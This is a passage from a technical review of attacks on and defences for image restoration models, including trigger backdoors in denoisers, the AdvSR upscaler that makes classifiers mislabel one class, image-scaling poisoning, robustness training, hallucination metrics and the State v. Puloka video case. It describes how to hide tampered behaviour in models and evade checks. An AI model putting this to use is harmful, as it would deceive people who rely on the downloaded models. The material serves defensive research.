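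In another version of the attack, the target output is the correct, noise-free picture plus a faint perturbation that misleads image classifiers in general. When the input contains the trigger, the denoiser removes the noise and adds this perturbation. The person who runs the classifier sees a clean picture with a wrong label, although the attacker has not modified the classifier.

Jiang and colleagues computed the perturbation on one classifier and tested it on three others, so the attacker did not need to know which classifier the victim used. The attack succeeded on 72% to 86% of ImageNet pictures. These rates count any wrong label, and the classifiers already mislabelled 28% to 36% of pictures after normal denoising, so the backdoor may not have caused all the errors.

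A backdoor still requires the attacker to get a trigger into the input. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid, 2026) presents AdvSR, a method developed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that needs no trigger. It trains an upscaling model to make a classifier mislabel one kind of object whenever that object appears, and to behave normally otherwise.

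The attacker chooses a source class, such as war planes, and a target class, such as tractor trailers. During training, each upscaled picture goes to the classifier, and the model's parameters change so as to minimise

L = L_label + λ L_image

L_image measures how far the upscaled picture is from the true one, both in pixel values and in the internal values of an image-recognition network. L_label is the usual classification error, calculated with every war plane labeled "tractor trailer" and all other pictures labeled correctly. The classifier's parameters stay fixed, so the upscaling model can lower L_label only by changing the pictures it produces.

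The weight λ sets the balance between the two aims. Because the two errors are on different scales, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues set it with a ratio r:

λ = r × (L_label at the start) / (L_image at the start)

With r = 1, both terms have equal weight at the start of training. The value of r was 0.05 for two of the three networks, EDSR and SwinIR, so faithful upscaling initially had one twentieth of the weight of the attack. It was 0.5 for SRCNN, an early and much smaller network.

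They started with published models for twofold enlargement and trained them further on 500 pictures from each class, which they had blurred and shrunk. For comparison, they also trained the same published models further with L_image alone. They used two versions of the YOLOv11 classifier, one that distinguishes five classes and one that distinguishes twenty. Each cell in the next table gives the comparison model's result first, then the AdvSR model's.

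| Classes | Network | PSNR (dB) | Planes labelled as tractor trailers | Planes with any wrong label | Other pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SRCNN | 26.59 → 25.99 | 4% → 82% | 4% → 82% | 98.5% → 97.0% |
| 5 | EDSR | 27.50 → 26.31 | 4% → 68% | 4% → 68% | 98.0% → 97.5% |
| 5 | SwinIR | 27.34 → 27.59 | 4% → 80% | 4% → 80% | 98.0% → 98.0% |
| 20 | SRCNN | 26.12 → 23.44 | 0% → 24% | 12% → 40% | 89.9% → 84.7% |
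| 20 | EDSR | 26.85 → 20.33 | 0% → 14% | 10% → 34% | 90.1% → 87.8% |
| 20 | SwinIR | 26.05 → 20.57 | 0% → 26% | 10% → 60% | 90.3% → 85.4% |

With five classes, the altered SwinIR made the classifier label 80% of the plane pictures as the chosen class, without lowering PSNR or affecting the labels of other pictures. Its output contained only subtle artefacts along edges and in plain backgrounds, and a buyer's usual tests would not have revealed the change.

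PSNR misses such a change because the average score barely falls. A score of 27.34 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of 120. If a model adds an unrelated pattern that changes every pixel by 4 brightness levels, the error rises by 16 and the score falls by 0.54 dB. If the model does this only for planes, which make up a fifth of the test pictures, the average falls by about 0.1 dB. Shrinking the output and comparing it with the input might not reveal the pattern either. Twofold enlargement creates four pixels for each recorded one, so many patterns would largely disappear when the picture is shrunk.

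With twenty classes, the attack worked much less well. The classifier put 26% of the planes upscaled by SwinIR in the chosen class and mislabelled 60% of them in total. PSNR fell by 5.5 dB, and the pictures had visible artefacts and distorted colours, so a routine quality check would probably have caught the problem. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the larger classifier may be more robust, or that the two training aims become harder to balance when planes are a smaller share of the data. They had also cut r to a quarter of its earlier value to allow for that smaller share. This gave faithful upscaling less weight, which may explain part of the loss in quality.

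The 80% is 40 of only 50 planes, so the statistical uncertainty runs from about 67% to 89%. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues find it surprising that SwinIR was the easiest network to attack, and suggest that more capable networks can hide such behaviour better. Three networks are too few to establish this, and EDSR, which is also far more capable than SRCNN, had the lowest attack success rate with both classifiers.

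The AdvSR paper presents the attack as a proof of concept and acknowledges testing only one pair of classes and one type of classifier. It also doesn't test any defences, including further training on clean data. The attack was trained against the exact classifier it later misled, but a real attacker might have to guess which classifier the victim uses. AdvSR has yet to pass the kind of transfer test that Jiang and colleagues ran.

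Unlike the other failures of restoration models, AdvSR requires neither an unfamiliar input nor an altered one. The test pictures showed the same classes of object as the training pictures, with the same blur, so the inputs were familiar to the model. The attack relies on the engineer trusting that whoever trained the model trained it only to restore images. Collecting more varied training data would not help someone who downloads the finished file.

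### Attacks on ordinary resizing

An attacker can exploit image processing that involves no learning. Classifiers usually accept pictures of one fixed size, so software first shrinks the input. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) describes how to make a picture that looks like one thing to a person at full size but becomes a picture of something else when shrunk.

This works because many scaling methods do not give all pixels equal weight, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains. If a program shrinks a picture from 1,120 × 1,120 pixels to 224 × 224 by keeping one pixel from each 5 × 5 block, it ignores the other 24. An attacker can replace each kept pixel with the corresponding pixel from the target picture, so that the classifier receives an exact copy of the target. A person looking at the full-size picture sees mainly the other 96% of the pixels.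 In restoration terms, nearly all of the visible picture lies in the null space of the shrinking step.

In a scaling attack, the classifier correctly labels the picture it receives, but a person sees a different picture. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier or its training data, whereas an adversarial perturbation has to exploit the particular way a network responds to its input.

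The cause is simple enough to fix with area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block. In the example, an attacker must then change the 25 input pixels by an average of 100 brightness levels to change one output pixel by 100, which anyone would notice. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing, which smooths the picture before shrinking it, completely removed the threat as defined in that paper and reduced performance by a couple of percent. It also found that only some of the resizing methods in popular machine-learning software are vulnerable by default. A neural network has no such simple fix, because its response to each pixel depends on millions of learned parameters.

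*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) combines scaling attacks with attacks on training data, so that a poisoned picture can look harmless to anyone inspecting the training set at full size, and the manipulation appears only when the training software shrinks it. In principle, this could get a trigger into the training data of engineers who download sharp photographs and shrink them themselves. They can prevent this by using a scaling method that averages all the pixels.

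### Restoration as a protective filter

Engineers can also place a restoration model in front of a classifier to protect it. The model is meant to treat an attacker's perturbation as damage and remove it, so that the classifier receives a clean picture. A denoiser or an upscaling network can serve as the filter. In diffusion purification, the system adds random noise to the input and then has a diffusion model remove it, in the hope that the perturbation disappears along with the noise.

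The perturbation can remain stronger than the added noise along its own direction, even when the noise is larger overall. Suppose an attacker changes each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture by 8 brightness levels. The perturbation then has a length of 8 × √3072, or about 443. Noise with a standard deviation of 25 levels is about three times as long, but it spreads over all 3,072 directions. Along the direction of the perturbation, the noise typically amounts to only 25, so the perturbation is about 17.7 times as strong there.

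Purification works only if the diffusion model replaces what remains of the perturbation with something more typical of its training data, so this protection depends on training data too. A model trained on everyday photographs may also make a real but unusual object look more typical, and the classifier would then be wrong even without an attack.

A filter's protection also depends on whether the attacker knows about it. If the attacker computed the perturbation on the classifier alone, even a mediocre filter may disturb the pattern enough to make it harmless. An attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the calculation. Ohayon and colleagues did this when they computed their attack through GFPGAN and a classifier together, although they were not testing GFPGAN as a defence. A test against attackers who ignore the filter is therefore weak evidence of its security.

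Adding a filter in front of a classifier can give an attacker something new to exploit, because an upscaling network can magnify a perturbation instead of removing it. EDSR did this under an attack designed to change its output image as much as possible. The attack did not aim for a wrong label, so it does not show how often a classifier behind EDSR would fail.

Diffusion purification is harder to attack because it uses random numbers and many denoising steps, but it is not necessarily safe. SRFlow, which also uses random numbers, was still about as vulnerable as EDSR.

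A downloaded filter also has to be trustworthy. Jiang and colleagues built tampered denoisers that would look like a sensible precaution in front of a classifier. When these denoisers received a trigger, they added the kind of perturbation that a filter is supposed to remove.

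## Trials of defences and repairs

### Disturbing the attacker's pattern

The simplest defences alter the input picture and leave the restoration model unchanged. Choi and colleagues tried two on the upscaling network EDSR, with an attack budget of 8 brightness levels. The first shrank the attacked picture by one pixel and resized it back before upscaling. This raised the output's PSNR from 16.14 to 25.01 dB, reducing the typical error from about 40 brightness levels to 14. The second, geometric self-ensemble, reached 23.47 dB by upscaling flipped and rotated copies of the picture, undoing the flips and rotations, and averaging the results.

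Neither trial used an attack designed to account for the defence. The trials therefore show that these perturbations are easy to disrupt, but not that a resizing step makes EDSR safe.

Resizing also harms ordinary pictures. *Adversarially Robust Deep Image Super-Resolution using Entropy Regularization*, a 2020 follow-up by Choi, Zhang and colleagues, reports that random resizing cut a smaller EDSR's score on unattacked pictures from 27.54 to 26.32 dB, which means about a third more squared error. An upscaling network needs the fine detail that resizing smooths away, though a classifier may not.

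### Making internal values more uniform

The follow-up instead changes how the network is trained, by minimising

L = L_image + λ L_entropy

L_image is the usual restoration error. L_entropy is the average of −log₂ p over the values in the last layer before enlargement, where p is the estimated probability of each value. L_entropy is small when most values fall within a narrow, common range. A small change in the input then tends to barely alter these values, so less of the change reaches the output.

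Under an attack designed to disrupt internal values, with a budget of 4 levels, the defence with λ = 1 raised the smaller EDSR's score from 31.65 dB to 41.03 dB, measured against the network's own normal output. Six networks were also tested against the 2019 study's gradient attack at budgets of 1, 2 and 4 levels, and the defence helped in every case except CARN at 4 levels. On unattacked pictures, the defence with λ = 1 lowered the smaller EDSR's score against the true image by only 0.26 dB. Raising λ to 10 gave more protection but lowered that score by 1.13 dB.

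Choi and colleagues also added random noise to the network's internal values during training. This did not help on its own, because the network learned to produce larger values, which made the noise relatively small.

They attacked the defended networks directly, which is a much better test than the one used for resizing. But a defence can make gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the weakness, so a stricter test would also use perturbations computed on an undefended network.

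### Training on attacked images

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, developed a version of adversarial training for denoisers. For each noisy picture y with clean original x, they search for an attacked version y′ and minimise

‖f(y) − x‖² + α ‖f(y) − f(y′)‖²

up to a constant factor. The first term rewards accurate denoising and the second rewards similar outputs for y and y′. If α is too large, the network can lower its loss by returning the same picture for every input.

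Their attack has to average zero over the image, so it can't brighten the whole image. It also replaces part of the ordinary noise instead of adding to it. At a total noise level of 15, for example, they combined random noise of standard deviation 8 with an attack of up to 7 levels per pixel (root mean square). The table gives PSNR on 68 grey-scale photographs at this total level.

| Training | Random noise only | Attack of 3 levels | Attack of 5 levels | Attack of 7 levels |
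|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.68 | 27.98 | 26.66 | 26.08 |
| Attacked pictures only | 31.53 | 28.74 | 27.43 | 26.68 |
| Hybrid, with α = 1 | 31.36 | 29.52 | 28.34 | 27.34 |

The hybrid method gained 1.26 dB against the strongest attack and lost 0.32 dB on ordinary noise. It is only a partial repair, since the attack still lowered its score by 4 dB. Yan and colleagues attacked the defended networks themselves but used only five steps, which may understate the damage a longer attack would do. The deblurring network Restormer lost nearly 4 dB more under a 20-step attack than under a five-step one.

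Estimates differ on how much performance on ordinary noise suffers when a model is trained on attacked pictures. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* describes training on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary noisy pictures, and reports no loss of performance on ordinary noise and fewer artefacts.

*Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* applies a related idea to face restoration. Its training method searches for changes that the model strongly magnifies, then penalises the magnification. The evaluation also measures whether a restored face still matches the person's identity, which matters because a model could become stable by making faces more alike.

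### When random noise is enough

Adversarial training is slow because it computes a new attack at each training step. Jittering adds random noise to the training inputs and takes about as long as ordinary training. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, prove that in one case jittering works as well as adversarial training.

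When all possible images lie in a subspace with many dimensions, the best linear denoiser against a worst-case perturbation of length ε discards the part of its input outside the subspace and multiplies the rest by a factor below 1. Training with more random noise also lowers this factor, so the right amount of noise produces exactly the same denoiser.

Suppose the images have an average squared length of 1, the noise within the subspace has a squared length of 0.16, and ε = 0.5. The formulas then give these results.

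| Method | Factor | Squared error without attack | Squared error under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Robust optimum | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Jittering that adds noise of squared length 0.31 within the subspace gives the factor 1/(1 + 0.16 + 0.31) = 0.68. Even the best linear method remains fairly vulnerable here, and its robustness makes it less accurate on ordinary images.

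In deblurring or MRI, the measurement process preserves some parts of an image much better than others. A robust method therefore has to balance accuracy against stability differently for each part, which jittering cannot do with a single noise level. Krainovic and colleagues conjecture which linear method is best in this case but do not prove it. In their simulations, jittering usually performed slightly worse than that method.

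Their tests on U-Nets agree with the theory. For denoising photographs, jittering gave as much protection as adversarial training and a lower error on unattacked pictures. For deblurring and fourfold accelerated MRI, it did better than ordinary training but worse than adversarial training. They computed the attacks on the defended networks and chose the noise level by testing robustness on separate data. Stronger jittering also made the output smoother, which may remove fine detail.

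The choice of noise level may help explain why earlier results conflict. The deep Wiener network that Gandikota and colleagues attacked was also trained with noise, but at constant levels, and it still failed badly. The two tests also constrained the attacker differently, because that attack limited the change to each pixel rather than its overall size across the image.

### Adjusting the network to each scan

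Test-time training addresses unfamiliar inputs. Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, first train an MRI network on two goals at once. Its output has to match the true image, and it also has to reproduce the measurements when A is applied to it. The error for the second goal is

‖y − A f(y)‖₁ / ‖y‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and f(y) stands for the whole reconstruction. This error is self-supervised, meaning that it requires no true image. When a new scan arrives, the computer can therefore adjust the network's parameters to reduce it for that scan alone. It sets aside some of the measurements and stops when the network's predictions of them begin to get worse. Without this rule, the network overfits to the incomplete measurements.

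The tests covered four changes between training and use, with 100 image slices for each. The table gives structural similarity (SSIM) scores for a U-Net, and its last two columns also cover VarNet.

| Training data → test data | Matched training | Unmatched training | Unmatched, after test-time training | Gap closed (U-Net / VarNet) | Minutes per slice (U-Net / VarNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
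| Knees → brains | 0.919 | 0.852 | 0.923 | 98.6% / 98.8% | 10.1 / 12.9 |
| fastMRI knees → Stanford knees | 0.716 | 0.683 | 0.723 | 87.4% / 87.3% | 1.2 / 1.5 |
| One type of brain scan → another | 0.903 | 0.851 | 0.907 | 96.3% / 92.7% | 1.6 / 6.5 |
| Fourfold → twofold acceleration | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.918 | 97.4% / 99.1% | 3.6 / 5.2 |

This is strong evidence that most of the distribution-shift gap in MRI can be repaired without new training images. However, the percentages compare two networks that both had test-time training, one trained on matched data and the other on unmatched data. For VarNet on the Stanford knees, the matched network scored 0.744 with ordinary training but only 0.730 with the new method. Measured against the ordinary matched network, test-time training closed about half of the gap in this case, rather than 87%. The new method also slightly lowered VarNet's scores on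 familiar data in two of the other three tests, but it raised the U-Net's scores in all four.

A hospital can't simply add test-time training to a network it already owns. If the original training had not included the self-supervised error, test-time training lowered VarNet's score in all four tests and the U-Net's in two. Computing time is also a serious obstacle, because at 10.1 minutes per slice, a 30-slice scan would take about five hours on one graphics processor.

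Training on similar images does little to raise low scores when the images are simply hard to reconstruct. On the hardest fastMRI knee scans, a U-Net trained on similarly hard scans scored 0.6865, and one trained on ordinary knee scans scored 0.6861. The low scores therefore come almost entirely from the difficulty of reconstructing these scans.

Later work tries to cut the computing time. *D2SA* (2025) first adapts to the patient, using what the slices have in common, and then refines each slice while keeping the convolutional layers fixed. It reports better images and faster adaptation across four MRI shifts. *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) adjusts fewer than 100 parameters, arguing that unfamiliar data makes some of what a network has learned less reliable than the rest. *Awaken, Then Scale* (2026) also proposes a very small adaptation.

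Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues did not test their method against attacks. Like data consistency, it could make some attacks more harmful by fitting the output to altered measurements. It also requires A to be known.

### Checking the output against the measurements

A user who knows A can also check a finished image x̂ by degrading it again and computing

‖A(x̂) − y‖

If the result is larger than the noise could cause, the image is wrong. The check doesn't alter the image, so it doesn't reduce its quality. It should catch attacks like the one that turned an image of a woman into one of a baby, if the user knows the blur.

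But the check can't detect an error in the null space of A, because such an error leaves A(x̂) unchanged. For fourfold enlargement in each direction, this space contains fifteen sixteenths of the image's dimensions. An attacker who knew about the check could confine the damage to the null space. A low result is also little evidence of accuracy for networks that already correct their output to fit the measurements, as VarNet does.

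Setting some measurements aside makes the check stronger, because the network then has to predict measurements it has not received. This tests part of what would otherwise be the null space. In the test-time training experiments, the error on these measurements predicted the true error well.

### Uncertainty maps and repeated restorations

Another approach is to have the model mark the parts of an image that may be wrong. *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions* (Macdonald, März and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of doing this. One of them, the interval network, gives some of the parameters of an existing network a range instead of a single value, so it calculates a lower and an upper limit for each output pixel. Training penalises wide intervals and true values that fall outside the limits. In the trained network, a wide interval warns that the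 pixel may be wrong. The method leaves the restored image unchanged, so it does not reduce its quality.

The second method trains the network to output a variance for each pixel. Dropout instead restores the same input many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the results vary.

Macdonald and colleagues tested them on denoising and on CT with a 30° range of angles missing. In one test, they attacked the restoration network to create artefacts in a small square. In the other, they added something unfamiliar, either black and white specks over half of a photograph or the outline of a dove in a CT scan. The table shows the correlation between the change in each uncertainty map and the affected area.

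| Method | Denoising, attack | Denoising, specks | CT, attack | CT, dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Predicted variance | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Dropout | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Interval networks did best in three of the four tests, but these results probably overstate their practical value. The results are based on the difference between the uncertainty maps for the altered and unaltered inputs, whereas a doctor has only one scan. The CT results also come from a single patient. The attacks targeted only the restored image, so the tests do not show whether an attacker could also keep the intervals narrow.

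Models that use random numbers can produce several restorations without dropout, but agreement between them is weak evidence that they are correct. In the two-pixel example, a sampler trained on nine copies of (0, 1) for every copy of (1, 0) has a 65% chance of producing (1, 0) at least once in ten attempts. If its training data contained only (0, 1), all ten restorations would agree, even when the true scene was (1, 0).

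### Detecting tampered models

None of these checks is designed for AdvSR, the attack that is hidden in an upscaling model's parameters and needs no trigger. Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, look for traces of it in the upscaled pictures. Reid and Duba-Sullivan also helped develop AdvSR.

Their detector measures how strongly each spatial frequency occurs in a picture, averages this over all directions, and groups the results into 256 bands from coarse to fine. A set of decision trees then labels the picture as the output of a clean or a tampered model. The detector does not alter the picture or need access to the classifier that receives it. The table gives the share of pictures the detector labelled correctly. Guessing would get 50% right.

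| Upscaling network | Detector trained on this network only | Trained on the other two networks | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 84.5% | 50.0% | 85.6% |
| EDSR | 97.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| SwinIR | 96.2% | 86.4% | 96.2% |

Detectors can depend on their training data, just as the models they protect do. The detector missed every tampered SRCNN picture when its training had not included SRCNN. Tampered EDSR and SwinIR models add power at the highest frequencies, while the tampered SRCNN mostly reduces it there, so the detector had learned to look for the wrong change.

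Reid and colleagues tested only the five-class version of the attack, and they did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could train the tampered model with an added loss term that keeps its frequencies close to a clean model's. Tests on clean models from other developers would also be useful, because ordinary differences in training can change fine detail too.

### Remedies tested together

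In their follow-up, Choi and colleagues trained the smaller EDSR with both the entropy penalty and attacked images. It withstood both kinds of attack better than it did with either defence alone. They did not test the combination on unfamiliar inputs.

Yan and colleagues' hybrid adversarial training provides the best evidence that one remedy can help with both problems. They trained only on artificial noise, then also tested the method on photographs with real camera noise. The table gives PSNR in decibels on three collections.

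| Collection | BM3D (untrained) | Ordinary training | Hybrid adversarial training | Training on real noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyU | 37.40 | 35.86 | 37.82 | – |
| CC | 35.19 | 33.56 | 36.26 | – |
| SIDD | 25.65 | 27.20 | 33.44 | 33.50 |

On SIDD, a set of smartphone photographs, the distribution-shift gap shrank from 6.30 to 0.06 dB, probably because the search for harmful noise during training exposes the network to many patterns that ordinary artificial noise rarely produces. However, the networks in this test used a larger α than those in the attack test, and the SIDD network also trained on stronger noise. The same training method therefore passed both tests, but with different networks in each.

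The result also covers only noise, where attacks and unfamiliar inputs are most alike. Ford and colleagues found the same link in classifiers, along with lower accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. Unfamiliar blur, rain or anatomy may need a different remedy, and test-time training is the most promising one where A is known. An obvious next experiment is to combine test-time training with adversarial training and attack the whole procedure, including the adjustment to each scan.

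## Invented detail in everyday, police and court use

Most trials of defences measure success in PSNR, which is a poor way to find hallucinations. Suppose one method slightly blurs a 256 × 256-pixel brain scan, so that every pixel is off by about 5 brightness levels. Its mean squared error is 25 and its PSNR is 34.2 dB. A second method gets everything right except one patch of 16 × 16 pixels, where it invents tissue and is off by about 40 levels. The patch is only 1/256 of the image, so the mean squared error is 40²/256 = 6.25 and the PSNR is 40.2 dB, which is 6 dB better than the blurred scan despite the false tissue.

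Other scores need no original. MUSIQ, for example, is a network that takes only the finished picture and predicts how highly people would rate its quality. A sharp face can therefore score well even if it is the wrong face.

*Hallucination Score*, a paper by researchers at the University of Waterloo and Samsung, shows how misleading both kinds of score can be. The researchers trained SeeSR, a diffusion model that enlarges images fourfold, a little further with different rewards. The hallucination score in the last column runs from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none).

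| Reward in the extra training | PSNR (dB) | MUSIQ | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 23.68 | 68.67 | 2.99 |
| Low squared error | 25.94 | 44.0 | 3.65 |
| Low squared error and a little MUSIQ | 25.63 | 75.0 | 1.61 |
| Similarity in a vision network and a little MUSIQ | 23.02 | 70.33 | 3.85 |

Adding MUSIQ to the squared-error reward raised the MUSIQ score from 44.0 to 75.0 and lowered PSNR by only 0.31 dB. Anyone judging by those two scores would probably choose this version, although it hallucinates by far the most.

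For the last row, the researchers rewarded SeeSR when DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, produced similar internal values for the enlarged picture and the original. This made visible hallucinations rarer than in the published model, but PSNR fell by 0.66 dB, which means the enlarged pictures were further from the originals pixel by pixel.

### A language model as judge

GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, assigns the hallucination score. It receives the small input, the enlarged picture, the original and written instructions, and returns a score and a short explanation. Under the definition behind the instructions, any content that could not plausibly have produced the small input is a hallucination. Content that fits the small input but differs from the original counts only to the extent that a person would recognise it as wrong. Garbled text, distorted faces and added objects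 therefore count for much more than a slightly different wall texture, which hardly matters.

To check the score, 11 people rated 276 pictures that three diffusion models had enlarged. GPT-4o's scores differed from the human average about as much as an individual rater's did, so it is a reasonable substitute for one rater. This is a modest standard if the raters disagreed a lot. Six runs on the same 3,000 pictures gave very similar scores, so chance variation is not a serious problem.

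The next table compares five methods on 3,000 artificially damaged pictures. Swin2SR is a network trained for accuracy, and the last three are diffusion models.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | MUSIQ | Mean hallucination score | Pictures scoring 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | 25.04 | 19.9 | 4.7 | – |
| Swin2SR | 25.75 | 44.4 | 3.4 | 19.3% |
| StableSR | 23.26 | 65.9 | 3.4 | 24.9% |
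| SeeSR | 23.68 | 68.7 | 3.0 | 37.9% |
| PASD | 23.55 | 65.5 | 2.5 | 56.5% |

Bicubic interpolation produces the worst-looking images but hallucinates least, as expected, since it leaves uncertain areas blurred. The diffusion models differ a good deal. StableSR's images score about as well as PASD's on the MUSIQ quality metric, but fewer than half as many are badly hallucinated. A generative model has to produce one of the possible images, but how often the result is visibly wrong also depends on the model.

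Scores also depend on the picture. Across pictures, the average correlation was 0.34 between diffusion models and 0.31 between Swin2SR and the others. Some pictures are evidently harder for all the models, but most of the variation is specific to each model.

For everyday uses such as digital zoom on a phone, it makes sense to count mainly the errors that people notice. *Hallucination Score* argues that generative models are not yet reliable enough for such uses, because a damaged face or sign is worse for the user than blur. Counting mainly noticeable errors is too lenient for evidence, because the pattern on a jacket may matter in an investigation even if nobody would find the invented version odd.

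### Planting errors to test the detectors

To test whether a score detects hallucinations, researchers need images in which they know where the hallucinations are. People cannot mark them reliably. When two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deliberately adding hallucinations to images.

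They trained a diffusion model on high-quality brain scans and used it to restore artificially degraded ones. Ordinarily, each denoising step also moves the image towards agreement with the measurement y. To create a hallucination, they reversed this movement inside one to three small patches:

next image = denoised image − λ ∇‖(1 − m)(y − A(x̂))‖² + γ ∇‖m(y − A(x̂))‖²

Here x̂ is the current estimate of the clean image, and m is 1 inside the patches and 0 elsewhere. The minus sign improves the fit outside the patches, and the plus sign worsens it inside them. This produces an "intrinsic" hallucination, which contradicts the measurement. To produce an "extrinsic" one, they kept the whole image consistent with the measurement but pushed the patches away from the true image. This error lies roughly in the null space, so comparing the image with the measurement will not reveal it. In both cases,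 the denoising keeps the false tissue looking real.

The researchers made three images from each of 1,450 scans, one ordinary restoration and one version with each of the two kinds of hallucination, for a total of 4,350. Inside the patches, the overlap between the tissue regions and the true ones was 0.36 in the hallucinated images, compared with 0.86 in the ordinary restorations. Two experts who tried to tell the hallucinated images from the ordinary ones were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

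The table gives the probability that a score ranks an image with a hallucination as worse than one without, so random guessing would give 0.5. LPIPS compares two images using the internal values of an image-recognition network, and MS-SSIM measures their structural similarity at several scales. SHAFE is a new score from Kim and colleagues, computed here with each of two networks.

| Score | Contradicts the measurement | Fits the measurement | Real restorations |
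|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| SHAFE with ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

PSNR and LPIPS were barely better than guessing on the planted errors. MS-SSIM did well on hallucinations that contradict the measurement, but when they fit the measurement, it gave the hallucinated image the better score about four times in five.

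SHAFE compares the restored image with the original patch by patch. If δᵢ is the difference for patch i, the score is

Σ wᵢδᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(δᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(δⱼ/τ)

so the worst patches get most of the weight when τ is small. Suppose that one patch in 256 has a difference of 0.5 and the others 0.05. The ordinary average is 0.052, which hides the bad patch, but with τ = 0.05 the weighted score is 0.49.

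The test on real restorations used 300 hand-labelled outputs from SwinIR, EDSR and ESRGAN. SHAFE's advantage there depends on the network it uses, since the ResNet-50 version did no better than PSNR. The labels may also be unreliable because the two experts agreed poorly, although deciding whether an image contains a hallucination is easier than marking where it is.

SHAFE needs the original image, which an investigator never has. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained a detector that receives only the restored image and the measurement. It scored 0.91 on planted errors that contradict the measurement, 0.77 on those that fit it, and 0.73 on the real restorations. The detector is useful for picking out images that need a closer look, but it is far too weak to certify that a particular image is free of invented detail.

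### What generative restorers can do in 2026

Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, ran 20 models on 354 damaged pictures. They made 147 of these by artificially damaging clean pictures from 21 categories. The other 207 had real damage and included old film, poorly lit pictures and surveillance footage. Fifty-six raters from the digital art industry assessed the 7,080 results. They scored each result from 0 to 4 overall, with 2 as the threshold for acceptable, and from 0 to 4 for whether its objects were correctly formed. They also rated detail and sharpness from −3 (far too little) to +3 (far too much). A second rating of a tenth of the results agreed well with the first.

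The most common failure was still too little detail. GAN-based models and those trained for accuracy never added too much. Diffusion models and general image generators sometimes did, producing extra wrinkles, extra railings or cluttered fabric. Errors in the objects themselves were worst in small faces, crowds, hands and text, where people notice them quickly. General image generators sometimes changed the picture's content, in one example moving shoes to a completely different position.

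The table gives overall scores for six of the models. Nano Banana is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a general-purpose image generator from 2025. Newer generators may do better.

| Model | Type | Large faces | Small faces | Crowds | Text | Surveillance footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPIR | diffusion | 3.07 | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.56 | 2.25 |
| PASD | diffusion | 2.71 | 2.06 | 1.70 | 2.11 | 2.25 |
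| Real-ESRGAN | GAN | 1.71 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.72 | 1.39 |
| HAT | trained for accuracy | 1.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.25 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | general generator | 2.14 | 1.78 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Nano Banana | general generator | 1.71 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.89 |

No model scored above 2.25 on surveillance footage, so even the best model's results were barely acceptable on average. Police would most want to restore this kind of picture, along with small faces and text such as number plates.

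The raters judged whether a result looked natural and fitted the damaged input. A convincing picture of the wrong person can do both, so these scores do not measure whether a face shows the right person.

Unfamiliar damage can't fully explain the low scores. The artificial damage came from a milder version of the process that damaged Real-ESRGAN's training images, yet Real-ESRGAN averaged only 1.30 on crowds. Yin and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to missing information in small regions and partly to complex shapes that the models have not learned well. Their test cannot separate these two causes because it includes no models trained on matching pictures.

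The categories are also small, averaging seven pictures each. Four of the seven researchers had helped to develop HYPIR, the highest-scoring model. On old colour photographs, the diffusion model SUPIR averaged from 1.20 to 1.87 depending on which of four settings the researchers used, so two people can run the same software on the same picture and get results of quite different quality.

### An upscaled video in a murder trial

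The best-documented court case is *State v. Puloka*, in Washington State. Bloomberg Law's *Judge's AI Video Rejection Evokes Broader Tech Evidence Issues* reports that the defendant was accused of shooting five people, three of whom died, outside a Seattle bar. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the jury could already see the original video, but the defence also wanted to show an upscaled version because the original was blurry and had blocky edges.

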